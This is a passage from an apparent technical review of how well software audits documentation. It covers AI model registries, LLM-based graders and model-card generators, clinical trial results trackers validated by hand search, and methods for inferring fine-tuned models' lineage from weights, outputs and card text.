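Some links lead to the wrong document. The cards for two older coding models from Qwen link to GitHub repositories that have been renamed and now describe Qwen3. A metadata tag for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 leads to an earlier paper, DeepSeekMoE, instead of the model's own report. A program that checked only whether these links worked would miss these errors.

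A document that covers several releases can cause a more serious mistake. The organisation page for BigCode, the project behind StarCoder, describes the training data for two generations of the model. The first generation was trained on permissively licensed code, and the second on a larger collection that also includes code with no licence. When Gemma graded this page for the first StarCoder, it cited the description of the second collection. An overseer who relied on that evidence might wrongly suspect that the original model was trained on unlicensed code.

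Documents about the right model can also contradict each other. The card for Code Llama 34B gives emissions of 65.3 tonnes for training nine models, while the paper, updated after a later release, gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve. Neither figure is for the 34-billion-parameter model alone. A registry with a single field for emissions would include only one of these figures, without the explanation of what it covers.

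These mistakes barely affect the averages. Removing the evidence about other model sizes lowered the mean from 2.71 to 2.70, and removing the misdirected links lowered it from 2.71 to 2.69. The mistakes matter much more to someone investigating a single model. One error can also affect several models' scores, because many models share documents. Adding the publishers' documents raised 158 scores, and 64 of those increases depended entirely on eight shared documents.

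*ES-Trace* recommends that AIBOMs record which model and version each document describes. If they also recorded the retrieval date and a fingerprint of the file, later readers could tell whether the document had changed.

Nine of the 26 models name training datasets in their metadata, and six of those nine have been tuned to follow instructions. Five of the six list only the data used for that tuning and omit the data used to train the base model. A coverage count would still include all five dataset fields as filled.

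The researchers could often find the missing data by following the lineage. In four of the five cases, one to three steps through the `base_model` field led to a model whose record listed its original training data. The fifth model, from the Granite family, was listed as its own parent. A registry could add inherited datasets to a model's record if it labelled each one with the training stage and ancestor it came from.

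### Checking the software that grades documentation

All the scores in *ES-Trace* come from a language model, so the researchers compared a sample with human judgement. Two of them, both doctoral students, graded 230 document-topic pairs without seeing the model's answers. They both graded the same 80 pairs independently and divided the rest.

On the shared 80, the two people gave exactly the same score 79% of the time, while the language model matched their scores 69% of the time. Agreement on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses and allows for chance was 0.87 between the people and 0.80 between the model and the people. Across all 230, after weighting to represent the full set, exact agreement was 76%.

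The researchers found no statistically significant difference between human and machine agreement, but with 80 cases, that does not establish that the two are equally reliable. The 95% confidence interval runs from a deficit of 0.19 for the language model to an advantage of 0.02. The language model seems good enough for averages over many AI models, but roughly one score in four would differ from a person's, so an overseer should read the underlying passage before acting on a single score. The program makes this possible by storing a supporting quotation for each "yes".

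A "no" is harder to check because the language model may not have seen the relevant passage. To save space, the program gave it only the tables in technical papers and the parts that matched a list of keywords, so passages that used other words may have been left out. The researchers therefore treat their scores for papers as lower bounds.

*AI Transparency Atlas* uses a cheaper grader that has been tested less. For each topic, the grader searches the web and gives the results to three language models. Each model labels the documentation as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Grading 50 models cost less than $3. The scoring suits an overseer better than OWASP's, since 45 of the 100 points are for safety evaluations and critical risks.

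However, the paper reports no comparison between these labels and human ones. It validated the program by running it on different kinds of models, which shows that the program can score them but not that the scores are right. The text gives the number of topics as 23, but the list of topics and weights contains 36, so it is unclear how many judgements the total represents.

The majority vote offers limited protection against errors because all three language models read the same search results. If the search misses a document, all three will probably mark the topic as absent. The vote would be more reliable if the models' errors were independent. In that case, if each model answered a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, the majority would be right about 97% of the time.

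Such failures could distort a ranking. The paper reports compliance of about 80% for xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and below 60% for most providers. Large companies may well document safety better, but their documents may also be easier to find. Human graders could check a random sample of 200 labels and estimate the error rate to within about seven percentage points. That would cost far more than $3, but without this check it is hard to tell how useful the inexpensive scores are.

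### Checking the software that writes model cards

Software that writes or rearranges model cards could help registries by putting information where extraction rules expect it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tests two such tools on 48 popular models. These were favourable cases because all the models had English cards of at least 1,000 words.

The first tool, MCTidy, rearranges an existing model card under standard headings. The researchers split each original card into separate facts, with a median of 69 per card, and one of them checked by hand whether each fact survived. The median card kept 93.8% of its facts in full, while the worst kept 47.9%. MCTidy tended to drop tips on using the model, among other things.

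The researchers also found invented or misinterpreted content in 147 of 1,440 subsections, or about three per card. They call this minimal because correcting it changed only about 1% of the text in the median card. For a registry, the number of affected subsections is more relevant, since each subsection could supply a separate field. Errors were most common in the subsections on intended users and ethical considerations, each affected in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, MCTidy copied the template's instructions for the ethics section as if they described the model.

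The second tool, MCGenie, writes a new card from a model's files and papers. The researchers removed the original card before MCGenie wrote the new one, then compared the two. An automated measure of similarity in meaning averaged about 0.9 out of 1, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because some of the highest-scoring subsections had little or no content in either version.

The researchers used a jury of language models to judge whether the new cards were correct. Two models checked each subsection against the files it cited, and a third settled any disagreement. By this test, 26 of the 48 cards (54%) were entirely correct, and most of the others had one faulty subsection. The researchers did not verify the jury's decisions, because this would have required specialist knowledge and a long search through the files.

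One of the jury's two main members was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that wrote the cards, and it may have repeated its own misreadings. In the test of MCTidy, a similar jury flagged 38 subsections as containing misplaced text, and people rejected 10 of those decisions. Nobody checked the subsections that the jury passed. The true share of fully correct cards could therefore be above or below 54%.

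Misreported sources accounted for about 60% of the errors that the jury identified. Some of these arose because the sources disagreed. For the speech model Whisper large-v3, MCGenie recorded an input of 80 channels of audio data and cited the paper, but the configuration file gives 128. A person might make the same mistake, but it would be easier to catch if the registry kept both values and their sources.

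MCGenie also did not recover everything in the original cards. The licence was missing from 25 of its cards, compared with 14 of the rearranged originals. But only 7 of its cards lacked a description of how developers had prepared the training data, compared with 20 of the rearranged originals. Only the same unverified jury assessed whether the added text was accurate.

A registry that scores completeness by counting fields would give a higher score for this added text whether or not it was true. A registry that accepts machine-written entries needs to store the source of each entry and show whether the owner has confirmed the entry.

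## Clinical trial trackers checked by hand search

Medical researchers have also hand-checked programs that look for clinical trials with unpublished results. Ethical guidelines oblige a trial's sponsor (the company, hospital or university in charge) to make the results public whatever they show, but many sponsors do not. Trials with disappointing results go unpublished more often than others, so doctors who read only the published ones can overestimate how well a treatment works.

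Trials suit this kind of test because they leave public records. Sponsors list them in registries, online databases open to anyone. The largest, ClinicalTrials.gov, has run in the United States since 2000, and the European Union has its own. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2004, according to a history in the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Ensuring that the results of all clinical trials are posted in France* (2025). Each trial has a unique number, which its researchers should quote in any article about it.

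Clinical trial results can appear as a summary posted on the trial registry, as a journal article, or both. A tracker is software that searches for the results of completed trials and lists the sponsors whose trials seem to have none. Like a blank parent field in a model registry, an "unreported" label can mean either that there is nothing to find or that the software missed it. For several trackers, people have checked which is true by searching for the results by hand.

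### Matching trials to articles by number

*The TrialsTracker* (Powell-Smith, Goldacre and colleagues, 2016) presents the first tracker to monitor sponsors continuously. The tracker downloaded the records on ClinicalTrials.gov and kept trials that had finished more than two years earlier, going back to 2006. It left out trials in the earliest phase of drug testing, trials whose sponsors had applied to delay their results, and sponsors with 30 trials or fewer.

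The program first checked whether the registry entry contained posted results. It then searched PubMed, the main index of medical articles, for the trial's registration number. It searched titles and abstracts as well as PubMed's field for registration numbers, because some records have the number only in the title or abstract. It ignored articles published before the trial ended and used a standard filter to exclude study plans and commentaries.

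By October 2016 the tracker had found no results for 11,714 of 25,927 trials (45.2%). The share was 27.2% for industry sponsors and 56.4% for sponsors outside industry and the US government. A public website named and ranked sponsors. The drug company Sanofi ranked first for missing results, which affected 285 of its 435 trials, while another company, Shire, had none missing for its 96 trials.

### Matching totals, mismatched trials

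Powell-Smith and colleagues compared their output with an earlier hand search by Chen and colleagues, which covered trials at 51 American academic medical centres. The two had 2,562 trials in common.

| | Hand search found results | Hand search found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker found results | 1,149 | 382 | 1,531 |
| Tracker found none | 497 | 534 | 1,031 |
| Total | 1,646 | 916 | 2,562 |

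The tracker and the hand search disagreed on whether 879 trials (34%) had results, although their totals were close. The tracker found results for 60% of the trials and the hand search for 64% (the paper gives 66%, which does not match its own counts). If the tracker had picked its 1,531 trials at random, the two would still have agreed on about 53%, so the actual agreement of 66% is only modestly better than chance.

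If the hand search was always right, the tracker had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 58%. The totals match because the tracker's 497 misses and 382 apparent false finds nearly cancel out. Individual trials are still misclassified, and 48% of those the tracker flagged as unreported had results.

Some of the 382 may not be errors. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) dates the search by Chen and colleagues to between January and July 2014, more than two years before the tracker's count. Sponsors could have published results in between. If they did so for all 382, then 79% of the trials had results by 2016 and the tracker found 75% of those. Its total of 60% would then be 19 points too low, and the close match would be due in large part to comparing counts from different years. The delay can't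 explain the 497, since results that people found in 2014 were almost certainly still public in 2016.

### One sponsor's complaint

Errors that cancel out across thousands of trials may not cancel out for one sponsor. The non-profit European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC) objected to its ranking in TrialsTracker. In *Comment on the “TrialsTracker”*, Coens and Bogaerts (2017) went through the EORTC's 29 eligible trials, 15 (52%) of which the tracker had marked as unreported.

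Twelve of the 15 trials had published results. In nine cases, the article gave the trial's number and ClinicalTrials.gov linked to the article, but PubMed's field for the number was empty. The other three articles were recent and did not include the number. The remaining three trials, about 10% of the 29, had no published results, and researchers were still working on them. Coens and Bogaerts work for the EORTC, so they had a reason to look hard for mistakes, but anyone can check the articles they list. By their count, the tracker had found 14 of the 26 trials with published results, a sensitivity of 54%.

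The tracker also gave credit for the wrong articles. For example, it missed the main report of an ovarian cancer trial but counted the trial as reported because it had found two later articles about patient subgroups. Coens and Bogaerts point out that any article with the right number would count, even one with none of the trial's main results. A sponsor could also improve its score by never marking its trials as completed.

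Powell-Smith and colleagues could have avoided the nine errors by accepting the links in the registry entries. They tried this and found the links "often erroneous", commonly leading to unrelated studies from years before. Staff at ClinicalTrials.gov confirmed that nobody checks that field. Because 2,263 eligible trials had such a link but no posted results, accepting every link could have lowered the unreported share by up to nine percentage points, but it would have credited some sponsors with other people's work. Developers of AI registries face the same choice when they decide whether to trust a parent model's name that an owner typed in.

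### The Rennes study

The most thorough check of a tracker, and one of the smallest, tested the French Open Science Monitor, a government tool that automatically tracks whether trials in France have reported results. In *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*, Alix-Doucet, Vinatier and colleagues (2024) examined the 93 completed trials that the monitor listed for Rennes University Hospital, where several of the researchers worked.

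The hand searchers began with the hospital's internal database of studies and publications. If that produced nothing, they searched Google Scholar for the trial's number, then emailed the lead researcher and sent up to two reminders. Finally, they searched PubMed for articles by that researcher. They counted a trial as reported only if an article gave the main planned outcome for all participants.

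The monitor had found results for 10 trials (11%), all of them genuine, and the researchers found results for 36 (39%). The monitor's sensitivity was therefore 28%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (about 16% to 44%) because only 36 trials had reported results. For another 18 trials, only secondary findings, such as preliminary results, had been published.

None of the 93 trials had results posted on a registry, which helps to explain why the monitor did so much worse than TrialsTracker. Software can easily detect posted results, and they count toward TrialsTracker's score. Every result at Rennes was in a journal article, and many of the missed articles did not give the trial's number, even in the full text.

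The paper gives the monitor's negative predictive value, the share of its "no results" labels that were correct, as 0.31, but that is the share that were wrong. The monitor labeled 83 trials "no results", and 57 of them had no main results, so the correct value is 57/83, or 0.69.

TrialsTracker had a much higher sensitivity than the French monitor, yet only 52% of its "unreported" labels were correct in the comparison with Chen and colleagues. This was because most trials in that comparison had results, so the tracker had more results to miss. A blank in a registry is therefore weaker evidence that nothing was disclosed in a field where most people disclose, even if the software is better at finding disclosures.

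Trials with a statistically significant main result also had 4.7 times the odds of publication of those without one, after adjustment for size, design, budget and time since completion, though the confidence interval is wide (1.67 to 14.11). If 20% of trials without a significant result were published, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of those with one were published. In missing-data theory, the unpublished results are "missing not at random", and a better search engine would not find those that were never written up.

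That finding concerns whether results were published. Alix-Doucet and colleagues did not test whether the monitor was more likely to miss articles with disappointing results, and there is no obvious reason why it would be. The monitor's blanks therefore include both selectively unpublished results and software failures that may have nothing to do with the findings, and only the hand search could separate the two.

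Once someone had found the missing publications, staff added them to ClinicalTrials.gov for 54 trials in about 2 hours and 20 minutes, or 2.6 minutes per trial. The paper gives an average of 90 seconds, which is probably the median. Posting the results themselves was much harder. The team tried it for three trials and couldn't finish any, because the registries required more detail on side effects than the study documents contained. They estimated that posting results would take about a day per trial on the American registry and five days on the European one.

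Trends are harder to interpret because adding missing links to existing publications can raise the share of trials with results. Ouvrir la science's *The 2025 French Open Science Monitor* reports that, among French academic trials that ended between 2012 and 2021, the share with results rose from 31% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. Between those two measurements, the ministry had started discussing the figures with each academic sponsor. Some sponsors probably published old results, but added links could also have contributed to the rise. At Rennes, links alone would have raised the share from 11% to 39%.

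### Why links fail

The main problem at the Rennes hospital is widespread. Malički and colleagues searched by hand for the results of 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities, whose main data collection ended between 2014 and 2017. They found journal articles for 750. The registration number appeared in the abstract of 37% of those articles and in the main text of 45%, and the registry entry linked to 58% of them.

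A total of 919 trials had results in some form, including posters and conference abstracts. The registry had results for 500, and 276 had an article with the trial's registration number in its abstract. A simple tracker that checked only these two places would have found between 54% and 84% of the reported trials, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The 70% estimate for TrialsTracker falls in the middle of that range, although it comes from older trials.

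In *A systematic review of the processes used to link clinical trial registrations*, Bashir, Bourgeois and Dunn (2017) collected earlier attempts to match registries with articles. Twelve studies that started from registry entries reported separately how many matches they found by registration number and how many by manual search. In the median study, 23% of entries were matched by number and another 17% by hand. Bashir and colleagues warn that relying on automatic links alone is likely to exaggerate how many trials go unpublished. They saw no improvement over the years, but with twelve very different studies they could easily have missed one.

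Links also fail more often for some sponsors than for others. In the ministry's figures for French trials that ended in 2022, published in *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2025* (2026), 30% of academic trials had results, almost all of them only in journals. For industry trials the figure was 77%, and most of those had results on a registry. A tracker that found every registry result but only half of the journal articles would report 17% for academic sponsors and 72% for industry. It would miss nearly half of the academic trials with results, but only 7% of the industry ones. The ministry's figures come from the monitor itself, which may also have missed journal articles, so the true academic share is probably higher than 30%.

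Academic researchers also seem to quote registration numbers less often. Klatte, Sluka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication*, found them in 11 of 13 articles about Swiss industry trials but in only 18 of 38 about other trials. Their hand search found results for a larger share of industry trials (18 of 26, against 40 of 77), so industry may in fact report results more often, though these samples are small. A tracker that depends on registration numbers is likely to exaggerate the gap.

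TrialsTracker can also undercount the results that companies publish. *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* describes an informal check of 12 company trials that found some results on the European registry and on company websites that the tracker had missed. The check was too small to show how common such omissions are.

Later trackers avoid the matching problem by checking something narrower. The EU Trials Tracker checks whether results that are due have appeared on the European register, so it doesn't need to find articles. This works for monitoring that duty but reveals little about publication in general. The ministry's 2025 report cites an audit of 500 European trials in which 53% had results on the register and 77% had them somewhere. The narrower check also leaves out many trials. Only 8% of the California trials fell under the American reporting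 law that a similar tracker monitors.

### Registries that contradict each other

A tracker also depends on accurate registry entries. If a sponsor forgets to mark a trial as completed, the tracker won't count its results as due and won't flag them as missing. Fleminger and Goldacre (2018), in *Prevalence of clinical trial status discrepancies*, measured the problem using 10,492 trials listed on both the American and European registries. For 16.2% of them, one registry listed the trial as completed and the other as ongoing.

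In nine out of ten of these conflicts, the European entry was still marked "ongoing". A third of the trials listed as ongoing on the European register were listed as complete on ClinicalTrials.gov. The European register keeps a separate status for each country, and Fleminger and Goldacre counted a trial as ongoing if any country's entry was still open. They treat the "ongoing" label as the mistake because sponsors have to update it by hand.

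This error makes the sponsor look better than it should, while a missing link makes it look worse. Fleminger and Goldacre suspect that sponsors who neglect their entries may also be less likely to publish. If so, trackers leave out some of the worst cases. The number of outdated entries is probably higher than conflicts between registries suggest, because two registries can agree and both be out of date.

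*Reliability of Trial Information Across Registries for Trials With Multiple Registrations* (Speich, Gloy and colleagues, 2021) compared more fields for 197 randomised trials. All the registries for a trial agreed on its sponsor in 90% of cases, on its main outcome in 78%, on its planned number of participants in 63% and on its status in 46%. Agreement on status was much lower than in Fleminger and Goldacre's larger study, at least partly because that study combined "completed" and "terminated", while Speich and colleagues counted them as different answers.

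Registries also differed in whether they included a trial's results. Of 142 trials with results on at least one registry, 67 had them on every registry where they were listed. Of 114 trials with a link to the main article on at least one registry, only 11 had it on all of them. A tracker that checks only one registry can therefore miss results posted on another.

Speich and colleagues also interviewed staff from five registries, who mainly blamed sponsors for not keeping every entry up to date. One said of sponsors, "If you don't ask them, they don't tell you about the changes." Several registries now send reminders. Fleminger and Goldacre suggest that registries should also compare their entries automatically and publicly flag any conflict that a sponsor leaves unresolved.

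### Mistakes in the hand searches

All these estimates of sensitivity assume the hand search is correct, but people miss things too. In February 2024 the campaign group TranspariMED and its allies published a list of 475 trials in five Nordic countries that appeared to have no results. Two hospitals on the list then checked their own entries. Bruckner, whose own group had produced the list, reports what they found with unusual frankness in *Metascience fail*.

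Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen reviewed 38 of its trials. Fourteen were still not fully reported, but 18 had results. Some of those results had come out after the search, and the searchers had overlooked at least three. The remaining six appear to be registry errors, mostly trials that the hospital had cancelled without updating the entry. Haukeland University Hospital in Norway said that only one of its 15 listed trials was truly unreported and ten had never started or had stopped early. It did not share its data, so that claim is harder to judge.

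The California team took more precautions. Its searchers trained on 30 trials and identified the results correctly for 24 on average. Whenever one person found nothing, a second repeated the whole search. But the team didn't contact the trials' researchers. Malički and colleagues cite a follow-up to a similar German study in which researchers' answers showed that 6% of publications had been wrongly identified or missed.

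These mistakes can distort a tracker's score in both directions. If people and software both miss an article, the software's sensitivity looks better than it is. If only the people miss it, the software's correct find counts as a false positive. Bruckner advises sending the findings to the institutions before publishing them, which takes far less work than the search itself. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* describes another compromise, in which German researchers combined automated methods with manual searches.

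### Results that exist but are hard to find

Powell-Smith and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their tracker would miss published results. They argue that "research that is hard to discover is not transparently reported", and that because journals expect authors to quote the registration number, the people who ran the trial are solely responsible if an article leaves it out.

This argument has considerable merit. A doctor looking for evidence on a treatment will not do what the Rennes team did and email every hospital that might have tested it. Sponsors also have a simple remedy, since they can quote the number in future articles and add the missing links to old entries. They would have less reason to do so if a tracker accepted any article anywhere.

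The defence doesn't cover the nine EORTC articles, which included the number but weren't linked because PubMed's field was empty. The defence also changes what the result means. A tracker that searches by number measures how many trials have results that are easy to find, but the website presented its figures as a ranking of sponsors who had failed to share results. An overseer would act differently in the two cases, because a sponsor with hard-to-find articles needs to correct its records, while one with no articles has withheld evidence from patients and doctors.

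Coens and Bogaerts propose that registries add a field for the publication status of each trial's final results. The sponsor would fill it in and supply the reference, and registry staff would check that the article contains the results. An AI registry could add a similar field for where a model's parent is disclosed, but someone would need to check the entries. ClinicalTrials.gov had no such check for its existing links.

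### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Trial trackers and AI registries both miss disclosures outside the few places they check. The trackers' sensitivity figures can't be applied to AI registries, because they ranged from 28% to 70% for two trackers with the same purpose, and from 29% to 97% for different fields in records made by the generator ALOHA. Missed links also compound along a model's lineage, whereas a trial needs only one link to its results. But checking by hand search is easy to apply to AI registries, and the Rennes team needed only 93 trials to show that a national monitor was missing most of one hospital's published results.

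AI models are harder to track than clinical trials. Each trial has its own registration number, which stays the same from recruitment to publication. A model's repository name is less reliable, and copies can appear under new names with no link to the original. Journals have required trial registration numbers for two decades, yet more than half of the California articles left them out. An identifier for AI models would probably need to be part of the upload process, so that it did not depend on owners remembering to add it.

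A blank entry can also mean more things in an AI registry than in a trial tracker. A completed trial should always have results to report, but a model may have no parent, and a hand search of its documents can't always distinguish that from a parent the owner has concealed. A hand search can therefore measure how many disclosures an AI registry misses, but not the total number of parents it misses.

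Researchers can also find out which trials are missing from the registries. Klatte and colleagues started from a list of the 473 trials that a Swiss ethics committee approved between 2016 and 2020. They could not find 41 (8.7%) in any registry, and 128 (27.1%) were not on ClinicalTrials.gov, the only registry that TrialsTracker reads. No comparable list exists of every AI model that a company has trained, so nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for the Hub.

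A model's missing lineage can be easier to recover than a trial's missing results. If a trial's researchers never publish, no one can work out the results from the registry entry. A model's weights, however, are often public even when its documentation is blank, and they may still resemble the parent's weights after the owner has removed every mention of the parent.

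## Experiments in recovering missing lineage

Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly. The child's weights therefore stay much closer to the parent's than to an unrelated model's, and software can use this similarity to suggest a parent when the owner has declared none. Software can also compare how models respond to the same text, or search the model card's prose for the parent's name. Configuration files and tags are less useful for identifying the parent, but they can show how the developer made the child.

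### Comparing weights

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues published a method that builds a family tree from weights alone. It first measures how far apart every two models are:

distance(u, v) = average over all layers of ‖u_l − v_l‖

Here u_l and v_l are the weights of layer l in the two models, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent-child steps between two models. Adapters change each layer in only a limited number of independent ways, so for them the method instead counts the independent ways in which two models differ.

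The distance from u to v equals the distance from v to u, so it cannot show which model came first. For that the method uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few weights lie far from the average. Kurtosis fell almost steadily while a model trained on a narrow task and rose while it trained on broad data. Of two closely related models with narrow training, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. The rule reverses for broad training, so the user has to tell the software which kind each model had. For narrow training, the cost of a proposed link is

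cost(u → v) = distance(u, v) + a penalty if u has the lower kurtosis

The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance, so a wrong kurtosis reading doesn't always determine the result. The software then picks the tree with the lowest sum of distances and penalties.

Horwitz and colleagues tested this mainly on image models that they had fine-tuned themselves, arranged in trees of 21. A link counted as correct only if both the parent and the direction were right, which random guessing would achieve about 5% of the time. Accuracy was 96% to 100% for adapters and 94% for full fine-tuning. It was 90% for trees that mixed the two, although the paper's table also gives an inconsistent figure of 83% for the same trees combined. In a deeper tree of 121 models it was 79%. Reducing the weights in half of the models to 16 or 8 bits barely changed accuracy, and deleting 90% of the weights lowered it by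 only four percentage points.

The one test on models from the Hub used only five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose cards describe their ancestry unusually well. The method got three of the four links right but made version 1.4 a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings. Someone also had to decide that these versions had gone through broad training, since the opposite choice would have reversed the kurtosis rule.

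This method does not cover several kinds of descent. A distilled model often has a different architecture from the model it imitates, and the method treats models with different architectures as unrelated. Merged models have several parents, but a tree allows each model only one. In a small experiment with merged models, the researchers identified both parents every time, but they had only three base models to choose from.

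At scale, computing the distances between models is easier than storing and reading millions of sets of weights. Computing all the distances among 10,000 simulated models took about five minutes on an ordinary processor. The 2.9 million models on the Hub would form more than 80,000 times as many pairs, which would take roughly 300 days to compute at the same rate, but sorting the models by architecture first would remove most of those pairs.

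An owner who wants to hide a model's parent can reorder the neurons inside a layer and adjust the surrounding layers to match. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes its layer-by-layer distance from the parent much larger. The pruning and quantization tests don't cover this. High accuracy on undisguised models is therefore good evidence that a method can recover lineage omitted through carelessness, but much weaker evidence that it can recover lineage hidden deliberately.

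### Models whose weights are not public

Some companies let customers use a model without releasing its weights. For such models, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers lineage from the probability that a language model assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning raises this probability for the training examples, and a child model inherits most of its parent's increase. A model trained on arithmetic and then on translation should therefore still assign the arithmetic examples a higher probability than the original model did.

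For each task, the researchers calculate the average change in log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability, averaged over the words of the answer) between a possible parent and a possible child. If the guess is right, the child should have gained on one task, the one it was last trained on, and stayed level on the others. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, scores each possible link accordingly:

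score = largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, size of the largest loss)

A grandparent scores lower than a parent because the grandchild has gained on two tasks. A descendant proposed as the parent scores below zero because the supposed child has only losses. The software then finds the tree with the highest total score.

This works only if the collection contains every model in the family, which Ogawa and colleagues assume and do not test. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Base model A has a child B, trained on arithmetic. B has two children, C (trained on translation) and D (trained on summarizing). The training raises the log-likelihood by 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.9 for translation and 0.5 for summarizing. If B has been deleted, the software has these links to choose from:

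| Proposed link | Arithmetic | Translation | Summarizing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | +0.8 | +0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A → D | +0.8 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| D → C | 0 | +0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| C → D | 0 | −0.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The best tree is A → D → C, with a total of 0.7. The software reports D as the parent of C, although neither descends from the other. With B present, the same formula gives the correct tree. The method based on weights has the same weakness because it must also choose each model's parent from the models it is given. This is a practical concern on the Hub, because nearly 5% of the models listed as the source of another model no longer exist there.

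A wrong link of this kind does more harm than a blank. An investigator who found a fault in D's summarizing data would suspect C, which never used that data. An investigator who started from C would get back to A, but by a false route. A safer program could output "descends from A, parent unknown".

Ogawa and colleagues tested their methods on 25 trees, each with seven or nine language models. They gave the software the root of each tree and a list of every task used in training. They also included a method that needs only the models' outputs. It counts how often two models predict different next words, joins the models that agree most, and uses the known root to set the direction of each link.

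| Method | Correct parents, using the training examples | Correct parents, using similar new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the root as every model's parent | 32% | 32% |
| Outputs only | 62% | 51% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| TRACE-Set, a variant with a tuned threshold | 84% | 50% |

The last column is more realistic because an outside investigator seldom has the training examples. In that column, TRACE-Edge leads the outputs-only method by five points, a small gap compared with the variation between runs. For trees built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TRACE-Edge found only 23% of the parents, fewer than it would have found by naming the root every time. On one extra tree, where the researchers had updated all the weights and not just adapters, the outputs-only method found 87% and TRACE-Edge 50%. This evidence does not clearly favor either method. When TRACE-Edge also had to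 work out the root, its score fell to 48%.

Comparing the weights of the same models recovered every link, ignoring which model in each pair came from the other. An overseer who can get the weights should use them, and a legal power to demand access to them would improve lineage checks more than a better formula for comparing outputs.

Outputs may be enough to answer the narrower question of whether one model derives from a single named candidate. An earlier method, Model Provenance Testing, checks whether the two models' outputs agree more often than the candidate's outputs agree with those of a set of unrelated models. This does not establish which of the two came first, but an investigator with a particular suspicion can often settle that from release dates.

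### Names in the text of model cards

Reading the model card takes far less work than these methods. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) examined HuggingBench, a set of standard tests built from a December 2024 copy of the Hub's records. One test hides the base model of each of 2,055 derived models, 94% of them fine-tunes, and software must rank the likely candidates.

The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a method's scores over all cases. In each case, a method scores 1 if it ranks the right model first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, or 0 if it never lists the right model. If a method ranked the right parent first for one model and fourth for another, and missed it for a third, its mean would be (1 + ¼ + 0)/3, or about 0.42.

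TransE, the best method in the original benchmark, learns from the recorded links among models, datasets, papers and users to predict missing ones. It does not use the text of the cards. Podstawski reran it and got 0.549. A simple program that listed the model names in each card's body, in order of appearance, scored 0.542 with no training. The benchmark had already removed the metadata block from the cards, so the program could not copy the `base_model` field.

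The card-reading program put the right parent first in 54.2% of cases, compared with 44.2% for TransE. Their overall scores were nearly tied because TransE earned partial credit for ranking the right parent second or third, which is of little use to a registry that records one parent. The program found the right name somewhere in 54.3% of the cards, so the parent, when named, was almost always the first model mentioned.

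Ajibode and colleagues left free text out of their search for parents because cards mention so many unrelated models. That result suggests that using the order of the names avoids much of this problem, at least for fine-tunes. But the audit does not report how often the program listed a wrong name first when the right one was absent. The test also has no models trained from scratch, for which any name in the card would be a false parent. The program's specificity is therefore unknown, although its sensitivity on these models is about 54%.

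Listing the names from the card first and TransE's candidates after them raised the score to 0.831. The cases where the card named the parent contribute 0.542 of that total, so the other 45.7% of cases contribute 0.289, an average of about 0.63 per case. TransE therefore did better when the card did not name the parent than it did overall. The two sources tend to succeed on different models, so a registry would gain a good deal from using both.

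However, all 2,055 models had a recorded parent, and an owner who fills in the metadata is more likely to also name the parent in the card's text. The share of cards that name the parent is probably well below 54% among models with a blank parent field, whose records are the ones a registry needs to repair.

### Configuration files and tags

A model's configuration file seldom identifies its parent, because many unrelated models share an architecture, but it can show how a developer changed the parent. Quantization, for example, adds settings for the number of bits. Ajibode and colleagues found that child models kept an average of 98.2% of the settings in their parents' files, so the few settings that are added or removed are useful clues.

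SemFin records which settings and tags a model has but ignores the settings' values. A program that combines many decision trees uses 408 such features to predict five metadata fields. The study covers 317,133 language models. The table compares SemFin with two simpler methods, which copy the most common value among a model's relatives. It shows the better of the two for each field, counting only the models for which that method gave an answer.

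| Field | Already known | SemFin's accuracy | Copying from relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture type | 100% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Library | 98.3% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Task | 100% | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| How the developer made the model | 47.3% | 83.2% | 68.0% |
| Licence | 40.8% | 74.2% | 67.6% |

SemFin is most accurate on the fields that are rarely missing. Every configuration file in the study states the architecture type, and the researchers had excluded models without a task label. Only the last two fields have large gaps, and SemFin is least accurate on those, though it still beats copying values from related models by 15 and 7 percentage points. The paper reports a larger headline gain, 31.4 points, because it compares SemFin with the weaker of the two simple methods and counts that method's missing answers as wrong.

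SemFin fills every field, which Ajibode and colleagues present as an advantage. For a registry, this also has a drawback, because SemFin's weakest guesses look the same in the record as its best. A method that leaves fields blank when it has no evidence keeps the unknown cases visible.

Only the 82,892 models with a value in all five fields were eligible for the test set, so it came from the best-documented part of the collection. The researchers drew 16,579 of these models at random, keeping the mix of methods the same. As with any test on hidden values, the result describes only models whose owners filled in the field.

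The labels for how developers made each model are also a problem, because they came from a keyword search rather than from someone reading every model's files. The researchers searched the configuration file, then the tags, then the model's name for keywords such as "gptq" (a quantization format) or "chat" (taken as a sign of fine-tuning). SemFin then predicted these labels from the same configuration files and tags. The researchers removed any word that exactly matched a label, but related clues could remain. The search found no keywords for the unlabelled models, so they lack many of the clues that made the test cases easy. I expect accuracy on them to be noticeably lower than 83%.

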